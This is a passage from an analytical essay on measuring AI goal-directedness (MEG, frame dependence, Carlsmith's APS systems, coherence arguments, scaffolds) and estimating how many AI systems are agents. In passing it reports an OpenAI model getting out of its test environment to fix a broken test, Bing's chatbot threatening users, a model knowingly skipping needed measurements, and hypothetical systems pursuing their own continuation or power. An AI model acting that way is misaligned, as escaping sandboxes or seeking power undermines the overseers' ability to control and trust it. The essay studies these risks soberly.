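Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a yes-or-no answer, which does not suit a property that comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, add that the procedure can give different answers for essentially the same causal model, depending on whether the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms. Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random.

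The calculation starts with a utility function U, which says how good each outcome would be. For every average utility that a system could achieve, one finds the policy that achieves it while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This produces a family of policies that range from hopeless to perfect pursuit of U, with no further assumptions about how the system goes about it. The score comes from whichever member of the family best predicts what the system really does:

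MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, π′ is a member of the family, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. D is the option the system takes, given what it can observe, and n is the number of options it has. E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

Take a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, each equally likely, and goes to the correct side 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. For a single decision like this, each member of the family chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(βU), where β measures how rational the member is. A β of 0 means choosing at random, and the choices approach perfection as β increases. The member that best predicts this mouse also finds the cheese 80% of the time, so

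e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8

which gives β = ln 2, or about 0.69. Using base-2 logarithms, the average log-probability of its predictions is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72 bits. Random guessing gets −1 bit. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 1 − H(0.8) ≈ 0.28 bits out of a possible 1, where H is the entropy. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and report the same result as 0.19 out of 0.69.

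The score does not increase in proportion to success:

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

A mouse that finds the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.28, because avoiding cheese is as predictable as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. They also prove that doubling every utility or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the score, and that the score is zero for any outcome the system cannot influence. The maximum score increases with the size of the problem, and is 10 bits for a system that makes ten choices between two options.

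Often nobody knows what goal a system might have. In that case, one can define a set of possible utility functions and take the highest goal-directedness score among them. One can also choose a target variable, such as whether a mouse gets cheese, and allow every utility function over it. In this example there are effectively only three utility functions, because the mouse can like cheese, dislike it or not care.

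For systems that follow instructions, the target has to include the instruction. Suppose a robot fetches cheese when someone asks for cheese and water when someone asks for water. If the requests are equally common and the target is only what the robot fetches, it appears to choose at random and scores zero. If the target also includes the request, the robot receives the maximum score. People usually tell language-model agents what to do in words, so leaving out the instruction could make a very effective agent look aimless.

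For tasks with many steps, MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm starts with some value of β and works backwards from the last step to find the matching policy. It then compares that policy's average utility with the system's, raising β if the system's is higher and lowering it if the system's is lower, until the two are equal. In the mouse example, the mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and β settles at ln 2, where the matching policy's average is also 0.6. If the goal is unknown, the algorithm uses a neural network as the utility function and adjusts it along with β. This search can get stuck on a goal that is not the best one, so the result is only a lower bound.

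"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests its algorithm for computing maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for cliff squares and −1 for every other square. Wind sometimes pushes the system one square further up than its move would take it. One experiment raised the share of random moves in the policy from 10% to 90%. MEG for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to nearly zero, and MEG for an unknown goal fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

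In the other experiment, all the policies were optimal, but the goal grew from one square to four. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy is pursuing it. MEG for an unknown goal hardly changed, going from 34.3 to 35.4, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of only those squares predicted its behaviour well.

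### The choice of frame

So in CliffWorld, the policy with 10% random moves scores either 2.4 or 26.1, depending on which goals the researcher considers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on choices like this. They identify four: where to draw the system's boundary, which variables to use when deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call this set of choices a reference frame.

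The boundary can change the number of agents as well as their scores. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a reinforcement-learning program in which a "critic" estimates how good each action would be and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed causal graph of the program contains two agents, because the actor and the critic optimise different things, but a coarser graph contains only one. Their procedure also wrongly assigns all decisions to a single agent when a person and a robot share a utility function. This could be a serious problem for AI assistants, which companies build to serve the user's goals. An assistant that does this better might be harder for the procedure to distinguish from its user.

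Any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. MEG avoids the most trivial cases because the researcher can leave the system's own actions out of the target. If the target includes them, any deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because it can be credited with the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues say that calculating how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore not be very insightful.

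Agency can still be measured if people agree on a frame of reference, as they do when they measure a car's speed relative to the road. Abel and colleagues suggest that usefulness for prediction or explanation could become a rule for choosing frames. They acknowledge that their argument for frame dependence is philosophical and not yet formally proven. But there is no agreed frame for agency, and two estimates of the agent share that used different frames would not be comparable.

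Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and support this with variations on the mouse example that challenge formal measures, some more seriously than others.

If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching for cheese. MEG gives this mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that 0 is then the highest score any behaviour can get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That seems acceptable, since behaviour that cannot affect an outcome is no evidence about whether the mouse wants it. Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and say the verdict may depend on how one formalises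 the problem. On the most natural reading of the definition, though, the score is again 0, because every policy has the same utility, so utility predicts the mouse's actions no better than a random guess.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A player who wins a tennis match might have wanted to win, or to win in under an hour. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. The CliffWorld policy was ambiguous in the same way, since a narrow goal fitted it better than the one the researchers had given it. This may not matter much for a simple count of agents, which only requires that some goal predicts the behaviour well. But it matters a great deal for Grace's question, because a system that wants to do what its owner asks and a system that wants its owner's approval might behave identically for years, then use their labour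 very differently once they had a choice.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each watching the other. If they are competing, a mouse that moves away from the cheese could be bluffing or could have a bad sense of smell, and the other mouse's best response depends on which is true. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. AI systems that work alongside people and other AI systems would probably face this problem most of the time.

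### Simple devices and large models

A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm gets a perfect MEG score for each decision, well above the mouse that finds its cheese 80% of the time. This is because MEG compares the goal only with random guessing. Orseau and colleagues' test compares the goal with the best mechanical explanation, which makes the thermostat a borderline case. Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent unless the analysis includes its designers.

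The same problem affects software that, unlike a thermostat, does a lot of cognitive labour. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and a filter correctly sorts 99% of spam and 99% of legitimate messages. Its MEG for correct sorting is 0.92 bits per message, out of a maximum of 1. Few people would call a spam filter an agent, yet it could contribute more to a total weighted by use than most products that companies sell as agents. MEG measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour, so a count of agents would need a further condition, such as planning or the ability to adapt when circumstances change.

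MEG is hard to apply to large language models mainly because nobody has a causal graph of the situations in which people use them. A causal graph is not strictly necessary, however. For step-by-step tasks like CliffWorld, it is enough to run different policies in the environment and record the outcomes. One could perhaps do this for a coding agent, using copies of a software project. It would be much harder for an agent that negotiates with a company's suppliers, because nobody can rerun the same negotiation with different policies. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG cannot be calculated purely from observational data, so records of what the agent did are not enough. They also expect that the calculation may be intractable for large problems.

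MEG is also limited because it describes a system only in the circumstances in which it was tested. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that adding interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might help to distinguish a real goal from one that happened to fit, but they leave this to future work.

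### Applications to language models

The closest recent attempt to assess a language model in this way used only grids, where researchers can calculate the best move. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw a text map of the whole grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The main test used 300 grids of different sizes and wall densities, with ten attempts at each. The study measured how often the model made an optimal move and how far its pattern of choices differed from that of an optimal policy, but did not calculate MEG.

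The model made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on accidental features of the layout. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the grid had a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key.

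A utility function that assigned value only to the goal square would not capture that last pattern, and one that also assigned some value to the key would predict the model's moves better. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the model wanted the key or had learned from text about games that keys are usually worth collecting, which would be closer to a habit.

Partly for such reasons, Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity. They used probes, which are small programs trained to read particular information from a network's activations. The probes recovered some of the model's upcoming moves and a rough map of where the model and the goal were. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence helps to distinguish a system that has no goal from one that pursues a goal based on a mistaken picture of its surroundings, which is often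 impossible from behaviour alone. Even so, Arghal and colleagues say there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. In principle, a goal could be inferred from behaviour under strong assumptions, including that the system maximises utility optimally, but they think those assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

None of these studies estimates the share of AI systems that are agents. They cover only a few simulated mice and triangles, some small reinforcement-learning problems and one language model. Estimating the share would require testing a representative sample of AI systems, set up as people use them, on the same tasks, with the same set of possible goals and the same rule for drawing boundaries.

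They would also have to put the scores on one scale. Suppose a system makes 40 choices among four options each and scores 20 bits out of a possible 80. Its raw score is 20 times that of a thermostat that makes one perfect decision, but its score as a fraction of the maximum is only a quarter of the thermostat's. Neither scale is obviously the right one for aᵢ.

Orseau and colleagues' method probably offers the most direct route, because it gives a probability for each explanation of each system's behaviour. Instead of assuming even odds, one could treat the share F as unknown and choose the value that makes the behaviour of the whole sample most likely, by maximising

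Σ log( F × M(agent) + (1 − F) × M(device) )

where the sum runs over the systems in the sample. This is a standard way to estimate the proportions of a mixture, and it would remove the circularity in the prior. It would still need a good list of mechanical explanations for something as complicated as a language model, and nobody has one. If the list were too crude, almost every capable system would look like an agent.

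Even a successful estimate of this kind would count both systems that faithfully pursue their users' goals and systems that have goals of their own. One could separate the two by giving the same system many different instructions and measuring its goal-directedness towards outcomes that none of the instructions mention, such as keeping itself running or gaining access to more files. However, a high score might only mean that those outcomes were useful for every task. A stronger test would make them useless for the task, as Arghal and colleagues did with the key, and check whether the system still pursued them.

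## Arguments from training and economic incentives

Forecasts of the agent share rest mostly on arguments about why developers would build agents or why training might produce them unintentionally, because nobody can measure the goal-directedness of systems that don't exist yet. Most of these arguments predate the boom in tool-using agents, so readers can now compare some of them with what developers later did.

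### Demand for delegation

In her 2023 talk, Grace found economic forces one of the more convincing reasons to expect agents. A driver who uses Google Maps still has to drive, whereas an agent can take over the whole job once it has the goal. That is much of the reason people employ other people, and they will plausibly pay for AI that does the same.

The idea that advanced AI could remain a tool owes a lot to Holden Karnofsky, whom the essayist Gwern quotes at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky said that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then shows the result to a person in a convenient form, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate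 the two steps in nearly all modern software, so a very capable AI could be extremely useful without ever carrying out actions itself.

Gwern replies that the person who checks the results becomes a bottleneck. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a process takes, and the software's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

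1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. Making the software ten times faster makes the whole system only 1.8 times faster, and the overseer then accounts for 91% of the remaining delay. Removing the overseer would have doubled the system's speed before that improvement, but would multiply it by 11 afterward. The incentive to remove people therefore grows as the software gets faster, and may eventually outweigh the software being worse at some of what they did.

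Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the moves a program suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

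Chess is a favourable case for this argument, because the result is clear and a lost game does little harm. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents elsewhere. A reader who works in high-frequency trading commented that the industry's AI systems are among the most autonomous in use, but are very constrained in what they can do. So the need for speed may mean that people stop making individual decisions but still set the limits. AI systems would then be more autonomous without necessarily having goals of their own.

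*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people want services from AI, such as a car journey, a proof or a spacecraft design, and that no single service requires every ability an AI could have. The ability to develop new services would make AI general. If AI automates research and development, it can supply one specialised system after another, and systems to coordinate them, so nobody needs a single self-modifying agent that pursues goals in the wider world. Developers can also test specialised components separately, reuse them, and check them against competing versions. Drexler concludes that the practical incentives for building general agents are surprisingly weak.

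The AI services Drexler describes include agents with stable, bounded abilities, and he treats agents as one class of product among others. If AI developed exactly as he expects, a high share of systems could still be tool-using agents. The share would be low only under a definition of agent that required something like open-ended goals.

Specialised systems can also together form an agent. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines a company automating its chief executive's long-term planning. One system generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another breaks a plan into tasks for further systems. The combined system pursues higher earnings by legal and ethical means because its designers built it to, although none of its components has that goal. Drexler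 agrees that there is no sharp line between agents and non-agents, and that linked services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He and Carlsmith could therefore agree on what companies will build and still arrive at very different agent shares if one counted each component separately and the other counted the combined system.

Carlsmith adds that a modular design lets people do some of the sub-tasks themselves, including oversight. He expects this to be harder to sustain as AI gets faster and people slow the system down more, the same bottleneck Gwern describes.

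None of this shows how large the incentive is. AI Impacts' wiki page *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, which Grace last edited in 2024, offers only the judgement that systems that seek to satisfy preferences will probably often be more commercially desirable than tools.

### How much agency buyers want

People who want to delegate a task don't necessarily want whoever does it to have as much agency as possible. In the talk, Grace gives the example of a wedding planner. Most couples would like the planner to choose the flowers and music, but not to try to repair family quarrels in order to improve the seating plan. She therefore expects economic forces to push AI systems towards the middle of her spectrum, between having no agency and having a great deal.

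A commenter on the transcript thought this example was misleading. The commenter argued that people keep a planner's job narrow because they assume the planner would do other jobs badly. If they knew the planner was also excellent with money and family problems, they might just ask for a better life. The commenter accepted that companies sell many narrow AI products, but attributed this to the fact that it is easier to make a product that does one thing well, such as writing.

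If that is right, the narrow tasks people give AI today are a poor guide to what they will delegate later. As a system builds a good record, its users might give it broader goals. The agent share could then rise gradually even if the number of agents stayed the same. But people probably also keep tasks narrow for reasons other than a lack of trust. Some couples would want to decide for themselves which relatives should make up, even if they had a brilliant planner. Employers also limit what their staff may do partly so that they know who is responsible when something goes wrong. Grace's middle of the spectrum seems more likely to hold for decisions like these than for work where people care only about the result.

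### Carlsmith's 80%

One number in this debate could easily be mistaken for an agent share. Carlsmith gives an 80% probability that there will be strong incentives to build what he calls APS systems, on the condition that building them has become possible and financially feasible. A system must have three properties to qualify:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
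- Agentic planning: it uses models of the world to work out plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

Carlsmith's definition of an APS system is far stricter than the industry's sense of "agent". He says the Go program AlphaGo plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. Thermostats do not plan at all. His notion of an incentive, however, is broad. He says that if people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants them to be flammable. An incentive to build APS systems can likewise come from training methods that happen to produce them.

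Carlsmith's 80% is compatible with almost any share of AI systems being agents. He lists several reasons why an automated economy might rely mainly on AI without the three properties. Many tasks, such as translation and classifying proteins, don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, and specialised systems may need less of both. Developers might also avoid building systems with the three properties because of the risks, or because such systems might deserve moral concern. He expects systems without the three properties to play a key role in the economy in any case. The other 20% covers the possibility that systems without them are basically the only ones that matter, because modular collections or networks that don't really plan turn out to be enough.

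To turn this probability into an expected share, a forecaster would also need to estimate how common APS systems would be if the incentives were strong. If they did 30% of AI work in that case and none otherwise, the expected share would be 0.8 × 30%, or 24%. If they did 5%, it would be 4%. The 30% and 5% figures are invented, and the 80% estimate doesn't help in choosing between them.

It is also unclear what would count as strong incentives. In a later exchange about the report, one commenter suggested that spending more than $1 billion a year would qualify, while another had something much larger in mind.

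A published review of the report compares APS systems with self-propelled vehicles to argue that 80% is too low. When steam engines were new, someone could have raised doubts like Carlsmith's, for instance that existing engines were too heavy and weak to move themselves, and that this might be a clue to which machines would matter economically. The reviewer thinks it would still have been reasonable to be more than 90% confident that self-propelled vehicles would be useful if anyone could build them. Vehicles are also useful for the same reason agents might be. Something like a high-speed conveyor belt might be better for most particular jobs, but with a vehicle factory and some roads, people can move almost anything.

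One reader replied that the reviewer had picked a technology already known to have succeeded, and that hindsight makes its success look more predictable than it was. If Carlsmith's reasons for doubt should fail 80% of the time, one example of similar reasons failing is no surprise. The reviewer answered that the comparison was only meant to show that such doubts can be compatible with confidence above 90%, and that other arguments were needed to justify that confidence.

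One example probably can't show much, but the comparison with vehicles illustrates the difference between the incentive to build something and its share of the total. Vehicles were hugely successful, yet many of the world's motors are in stationary machines such as pumps, fans and refrigerators. Agents could also succeed and still be a minority of AI systems.

### Training for results

Training might produce goal pursuit even if developers only want models to be effective. Suppose they reward a model for completing long tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Files will sometimes be missing and commands will sometimes fail, so no fixed sequence of steps works every time. A model that notices such failures and finds another way to the same result will earn more reward, and training strengthens whatever produced that behaviour. After thousands of varied tasks, the model should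 be good at pursuing results in general.

*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that engineers cannot make them docile tools just by wanting to. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book about the dangers of AI. The article's evidence is striking incidents, such as an OpenAI model getting out of its test environment to fix a broken test, which are not enough to show how common such behaviour is.

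Carlsmith also suggests that training might favour agents because many useful tasks, perhaps most, have little training data. The cheapest way to automate these tasks might be to train a general planner with a broad picture of how the world works, then adapt it to each task with a few examples. Agents could then do work that doesn't require an agent, only because there is no cheaper way to automate it.

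Gwern argues that agency makes a system better even at tasks that look like pure thinking. A system can learn more efficiently if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute, and when to consult an outside memory, a program or the internet. Similarly, statisticians who check a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the cases that a fixed-size trial would need. Gwern also offers a proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

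But not all of these choices amount to much agency. The trading-industry commenter pointed out that picking one's training examples is very far from full autonomy. A program that decides how long to think about a chess position controls some of its own thinking, but only to serve a goal someone else chose. Another commenter argued that tools and agents would specialise more than compete, and that most of the intelligence would come from training large models to predict static data, with comparatively little from training them to act.

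Drexler argues that more optimisation for a bounded task makes a system's behaviour more constrained rather than less, because effort spent on anything else lowers performance. A component thoroughly optimised for one job would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He also denies that reinforcement learning systems seek their rewards, and that reinforcement learning has to produce agents.

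His objection is fairly convincing for a system that translates documents. It is weaker for a task such as running a business for a year, where almost any fact about the world might become relevant and a system that ignored most facts would do worse. Even then, training rewards the system for pursuing the task's goal while the task lasts. Under Carlsmith's definition of planning, a system can be an agentic planner once it has a task and have no objectives the rest of the time. The argument from training therefore supports the prediction that a rising share of systems will pursue goals, but gives much less support to the idea that those goals will be the systems' own.

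Bengio and colleagues' 2026 review of the evidence describes practices that fit much of what Gwern expected. Developers reward models for checkable results, reasoning systems compute for longer before they answer, and coding agents run programs and respond to the output. Drexler was further off on what developers would train models to do, but closer than Gwern on how they would put products together. ChatGPT combines several models with other software, and developers generally improve their models in a separate training process, while the weights of the version people use stay fixed.

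### Agency nobody asked for

Developers might also get agents by accident. In her talk, Grace describes training as a search. To make a program that recognises cats, developers start with a random network, show it pictures, and adjust its weights a little whenever it gets one wrong, until it works. They do this without knowing what happens inside. If planning towards a goal is an efficient way to do many tasks, a search for efficient programs might often find ones that plan, or that have a part that plans. Grace calls this a pretty open question.

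Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained only to predict text. People often write in pursuit of goals, and with enough optimisation, the best way to predict what they write might involve making and carrying out plans internally. The developers might not be able to tell. He also quotes a comparison with natural selection, which optimised only for reproduction but eventually produced humans, who plan explicitly.

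A tool might also lead people to turn it into an agent. According to *Tools want to become agents*, the best plan for reaching a goal makes the most effective use of the available resources, including the AI itself. A tool asked for the best plan could therefore recommend one in which it acts as an agent. Unlike a hidden planner, this kind of agent would still need somebody to accept the recommendation, unless people habitually followed the tool's advice without checking it.

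The main reason to doubt accidental agency is that people have often been wrong about what a task requires. Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record when they claim that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. When he wrote, it was unclear whether the systems that played the strategy game StarCraft or wrote complex code were planning in the relevant sense, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars also managed without much understanding of their surroundings.

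The reviewer who compared agents with vehicles responds with cases where the intuition was right. Self-driving cars have to find paths and recognise images, programs that search through possible moves are very good at board games, and automated warehouses use mobile robots rather than conveyor systems. The reviewer also thinks a selection effect makes such intuitions look less reliable than they are. The reviewer adds that some tasks require no inference from how humans do them, because anything that gathers data, builds a general model of the world, makes a plan from it and carries out the plan is an agent by definition.

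Neither list of examples gives a rate at which training produces agents without developers intending it. Forecasters should also avoid treating accidental agency as independent of demand. Carlsmith notes that both depend on how useful planning is. The more useful it is, the more buyers will want it and the more training will tend to produce it, so the two arguments strengthen or weaken together. Adding their probabilities as though they were separate routes to agency would give too high a total.

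### Copying people

Language models learn from text written by people, and people are at least somewhat agentic. Grace suggested in her talk that a system which copies humans well enough might gain some agency without anyone deliberately building it in. Her example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users as if it were trying to achieve something. Gwern thought the danger of agency inside tools was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, turned out to imitate agents well. Gwern considers imitation a form of reinforcement learning, since a model that learns from records of people acting is learning how to act.

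A model can imitate a character's goals without having them, just as an actor who plays a murderer does not usually want to kill anyone. It may write as an ambitious banker for the length of one story, then write just as readily as a monk. Carlsmith's definition excludes a model that merely writes an excellent business plan on request, because the model is not using the plan to choose its own outputs in pursuit of an objective.

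The distinction between real and imitated goals matters less once software carries out what the model writes. If the model plays a determined negotiator and the software sends its emails, the supplier who receives them faces something that behaves like a determined negotiator. Carlsmith counts a system as planning if it is close enough to planning to justify the same predictions. By that standard, an imitated goal can be real enough while the role lasts, but predictions based on it would probably fail next month, when the system is in another role.

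This argument supports a moderate degree of agency, since people are inconsistent and a model that imitated them accurately would be too. It also implies that the same model's degree of agency could vary between sessions, depending on whom the prompt leads it to imitate.

### Coherence arguments

Inconsistent systems undo their own work, and several theorists have argued that this creates pressure towards more consistent pursuit of goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a shopping assistant that offers $5 a week for a gym membership. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than $5 would have bought at the start. An assistant that prefers better memberships and more money, but weighs them differently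 each time, could keep losing money this way, so the assistant or its maker has a reason to correct the inconsistency.

"Coherence arguments" generalise from such cases to the claim that anything that cares about outcomes does best by assigning consistent values to those outcomes and maximising expected utility, like the ideal agent at the top of Grace's spectrum. Some people concluded that a superintelligent system, being rational, would have to maximise expected utility and would therefore pursue goals in ways that could threaten humans.

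Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that assuming a system maximises expected utility does not rule out any behaviour, because every behaviour maximises some utility function. Even a robot that lies on the floor twitching maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else. So a system can be coherent without being goal-directed in any sense that should worry people. AI Impacts accepts this as a matter of logic in its summary of the debate.

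Grace replied that logic is the wrong test, because a forecast depends on whether coherence makes some behaviour more likely. She also argued that behaviour that fits coherent preferences may not come from them. A couple in a parked car may be happy where they are, or they may be unable to agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The car stands still either way, but only the couple who disagree have a reason to change something, and they will probably drive off once they agree. A twitching robot with conflicting preferences would similarly have a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a utility function that fits every twitch.

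Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed on average. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one would probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is much less likely to come to prefer some intricate sequence of trades. The new creature would resemble the original but waste less, just as a company achieves more under one chief executive than under three who take turns and reverse one another's policies.

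In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah said that he had not been attacking this argument. He agreed that it works if a system already cares about reasonably simple things, but said that this assumes goal-directedness from the start. His point was that intelligence alone does not imply caring about anything. He doubted, for example, that "caring about things" accurately described GPT-3. Grace proposed separating systems with weak goals, which have some sort of drive towards something at least some of the time, from systems that pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. They agreed that coherence could push a system from weak goals towards strong ones, that it probably has no effect on a system with no goals, and that nobody knows how strong the push is in between.

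Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised a problem that this agreement leaves open. Grace's reply relies on preferences inside the system that are distinct from its behaviour, but nobody has a good account of what those are in a real system. He compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are clearly related to health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver to maximise health points would go badly wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo responded that a proof that doctors should use something like health points to decide whom to treat first would still be a big step forward. Ngo accepted that the idea could be useful for that purpose, but he worried about using it to understand how the system works inside.

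The agreement between Grace and Shah is more useful for estimating the agent share than either of their starting positions. If the push acts only on systems that already have weak goals, route planners could stay tools indefinitely while systems with some agency became more agentic. AI systems would then tend to divide into two groups, and a threshold for agency would become easier to draw. This could be very slow, however. Grace notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, although engineers can redesign a computer much faster than evolution can redesign a person.

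Competition could also raise the share, if consistent agents waste less and use the savings to expand. The increase depends heavily on the size of their advantage. If agents start with 10% of AI labour, and the ratio of their labour to other AI labour grows by 10% a year, they will do 43% of the total after 20 years. If the ratio grows by only 1% a year, they will do 12%.

The calculation also assumes that agents' gains go into more agents. In her talk, Grace pointed out that if AI systems cannot own or earn money, and humans receive whatever the systems produce, it is less clear that capable systems would gain power over time. The owner of a profitable agent could instead spend the profits on tools or personal consumption.

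### One model, several uses

Much of the agency in current AI systems comes from the scaffold, the software around the model, which can turn a chatbot's model into an agent without changing its weights. These arguments, however, often treat agency as something a system acquires in training and then keeps. Karnofsky distinguishes between showing a result and carrying it out, but the difference may be only a small change in the scaffold. According to one commenter, it took only a few weeks in 2020 for someone to connect OpenAI's language model to a command line and try to make it run by itself. The scaffold can also supply the planning by repeatedly prompting the model to make a plan, criticise it, carry it out and review the result.

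Conversion also works in the other direction. A company can train a model to use tools and then offer it as a chatbot without access to any. That chatbot is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, regardless of how the model was trained.

The share of models trained as agents can therefore be a poor estimate of the share of work done by agents. If ten models each do the same amount of work, and developers trained two as agents and eight to answer questions, the share of agents by training is 20%. If customers run the eight in agent scaffolds for 30% of their work and use the two as plain chatbots for half of theirs, the agents' share of the work is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30%, or 34%. If a new scaffold became popular and the 30% rose to 60%, the agents' share would rise to 58%, even if no one trained a new model.

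How easily people can turn a model into an agent depends on its training. A model that has never learned from the results of its own actions may lose track of a long task, and no scaffold can fully make up for that. Training models on the results of their actions increases the number that people can usefully run as agents, while customers decide how much of those models' work is agentic.

Forecasters should therefore count tool-using agents at the point of use. Goal-directed agents are harder to count because their goals may lie partly in the model's weights. If training gave a model a lasting goal, the model would still have that goal without its tools. It could do less to achieve the goal, but it might still pursue it through the advice it gave. If the goal came from the scaffold's instructions, it would disappear when those instructions were removed. To find out which is true of a particular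 model, a forecaster would have to test it both with and without the scaffold.

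## Laboratory tests of language models

Researchers have mostly tested models with little or no scaffold. They give a model a small task or a long series of choices, then check whether a goal or a consistent set of preferences explains the results.

### Ability and willingness

A model that does a task badly may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the degree to which a model uses the abilities it has towards a given goal. MEG, by contrast, falls when a system is clumsy as well as when it is indifferent. Their score is

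GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allowed.

The experiments used Blocksworld, a text simulation in which a model stacks blocks by writing commands. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model could measure them any number of times, but each measurement had a typical random error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, averaging 16 measurements would reduce the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm.

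The experimenters tested how well a model could measure by asking it to estimate the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulated builders that made similar errors but always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The simulated towers showed what the model could have achieved if it had fully used its abilities.

Random choices give an average tower of 15 cm. Suppose one model measures well enough to average 17 cm but builds towers that average 16 cm. Its score is 1/2, because it gained 1 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm. Suppose another model also averages 16 cm, but measures so badly that it couldn't expect to do better. Its score is 1.

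In the other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers while some commands went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted them, or do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead with a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use, and their shortfall was small enough that it might have been due to chance.

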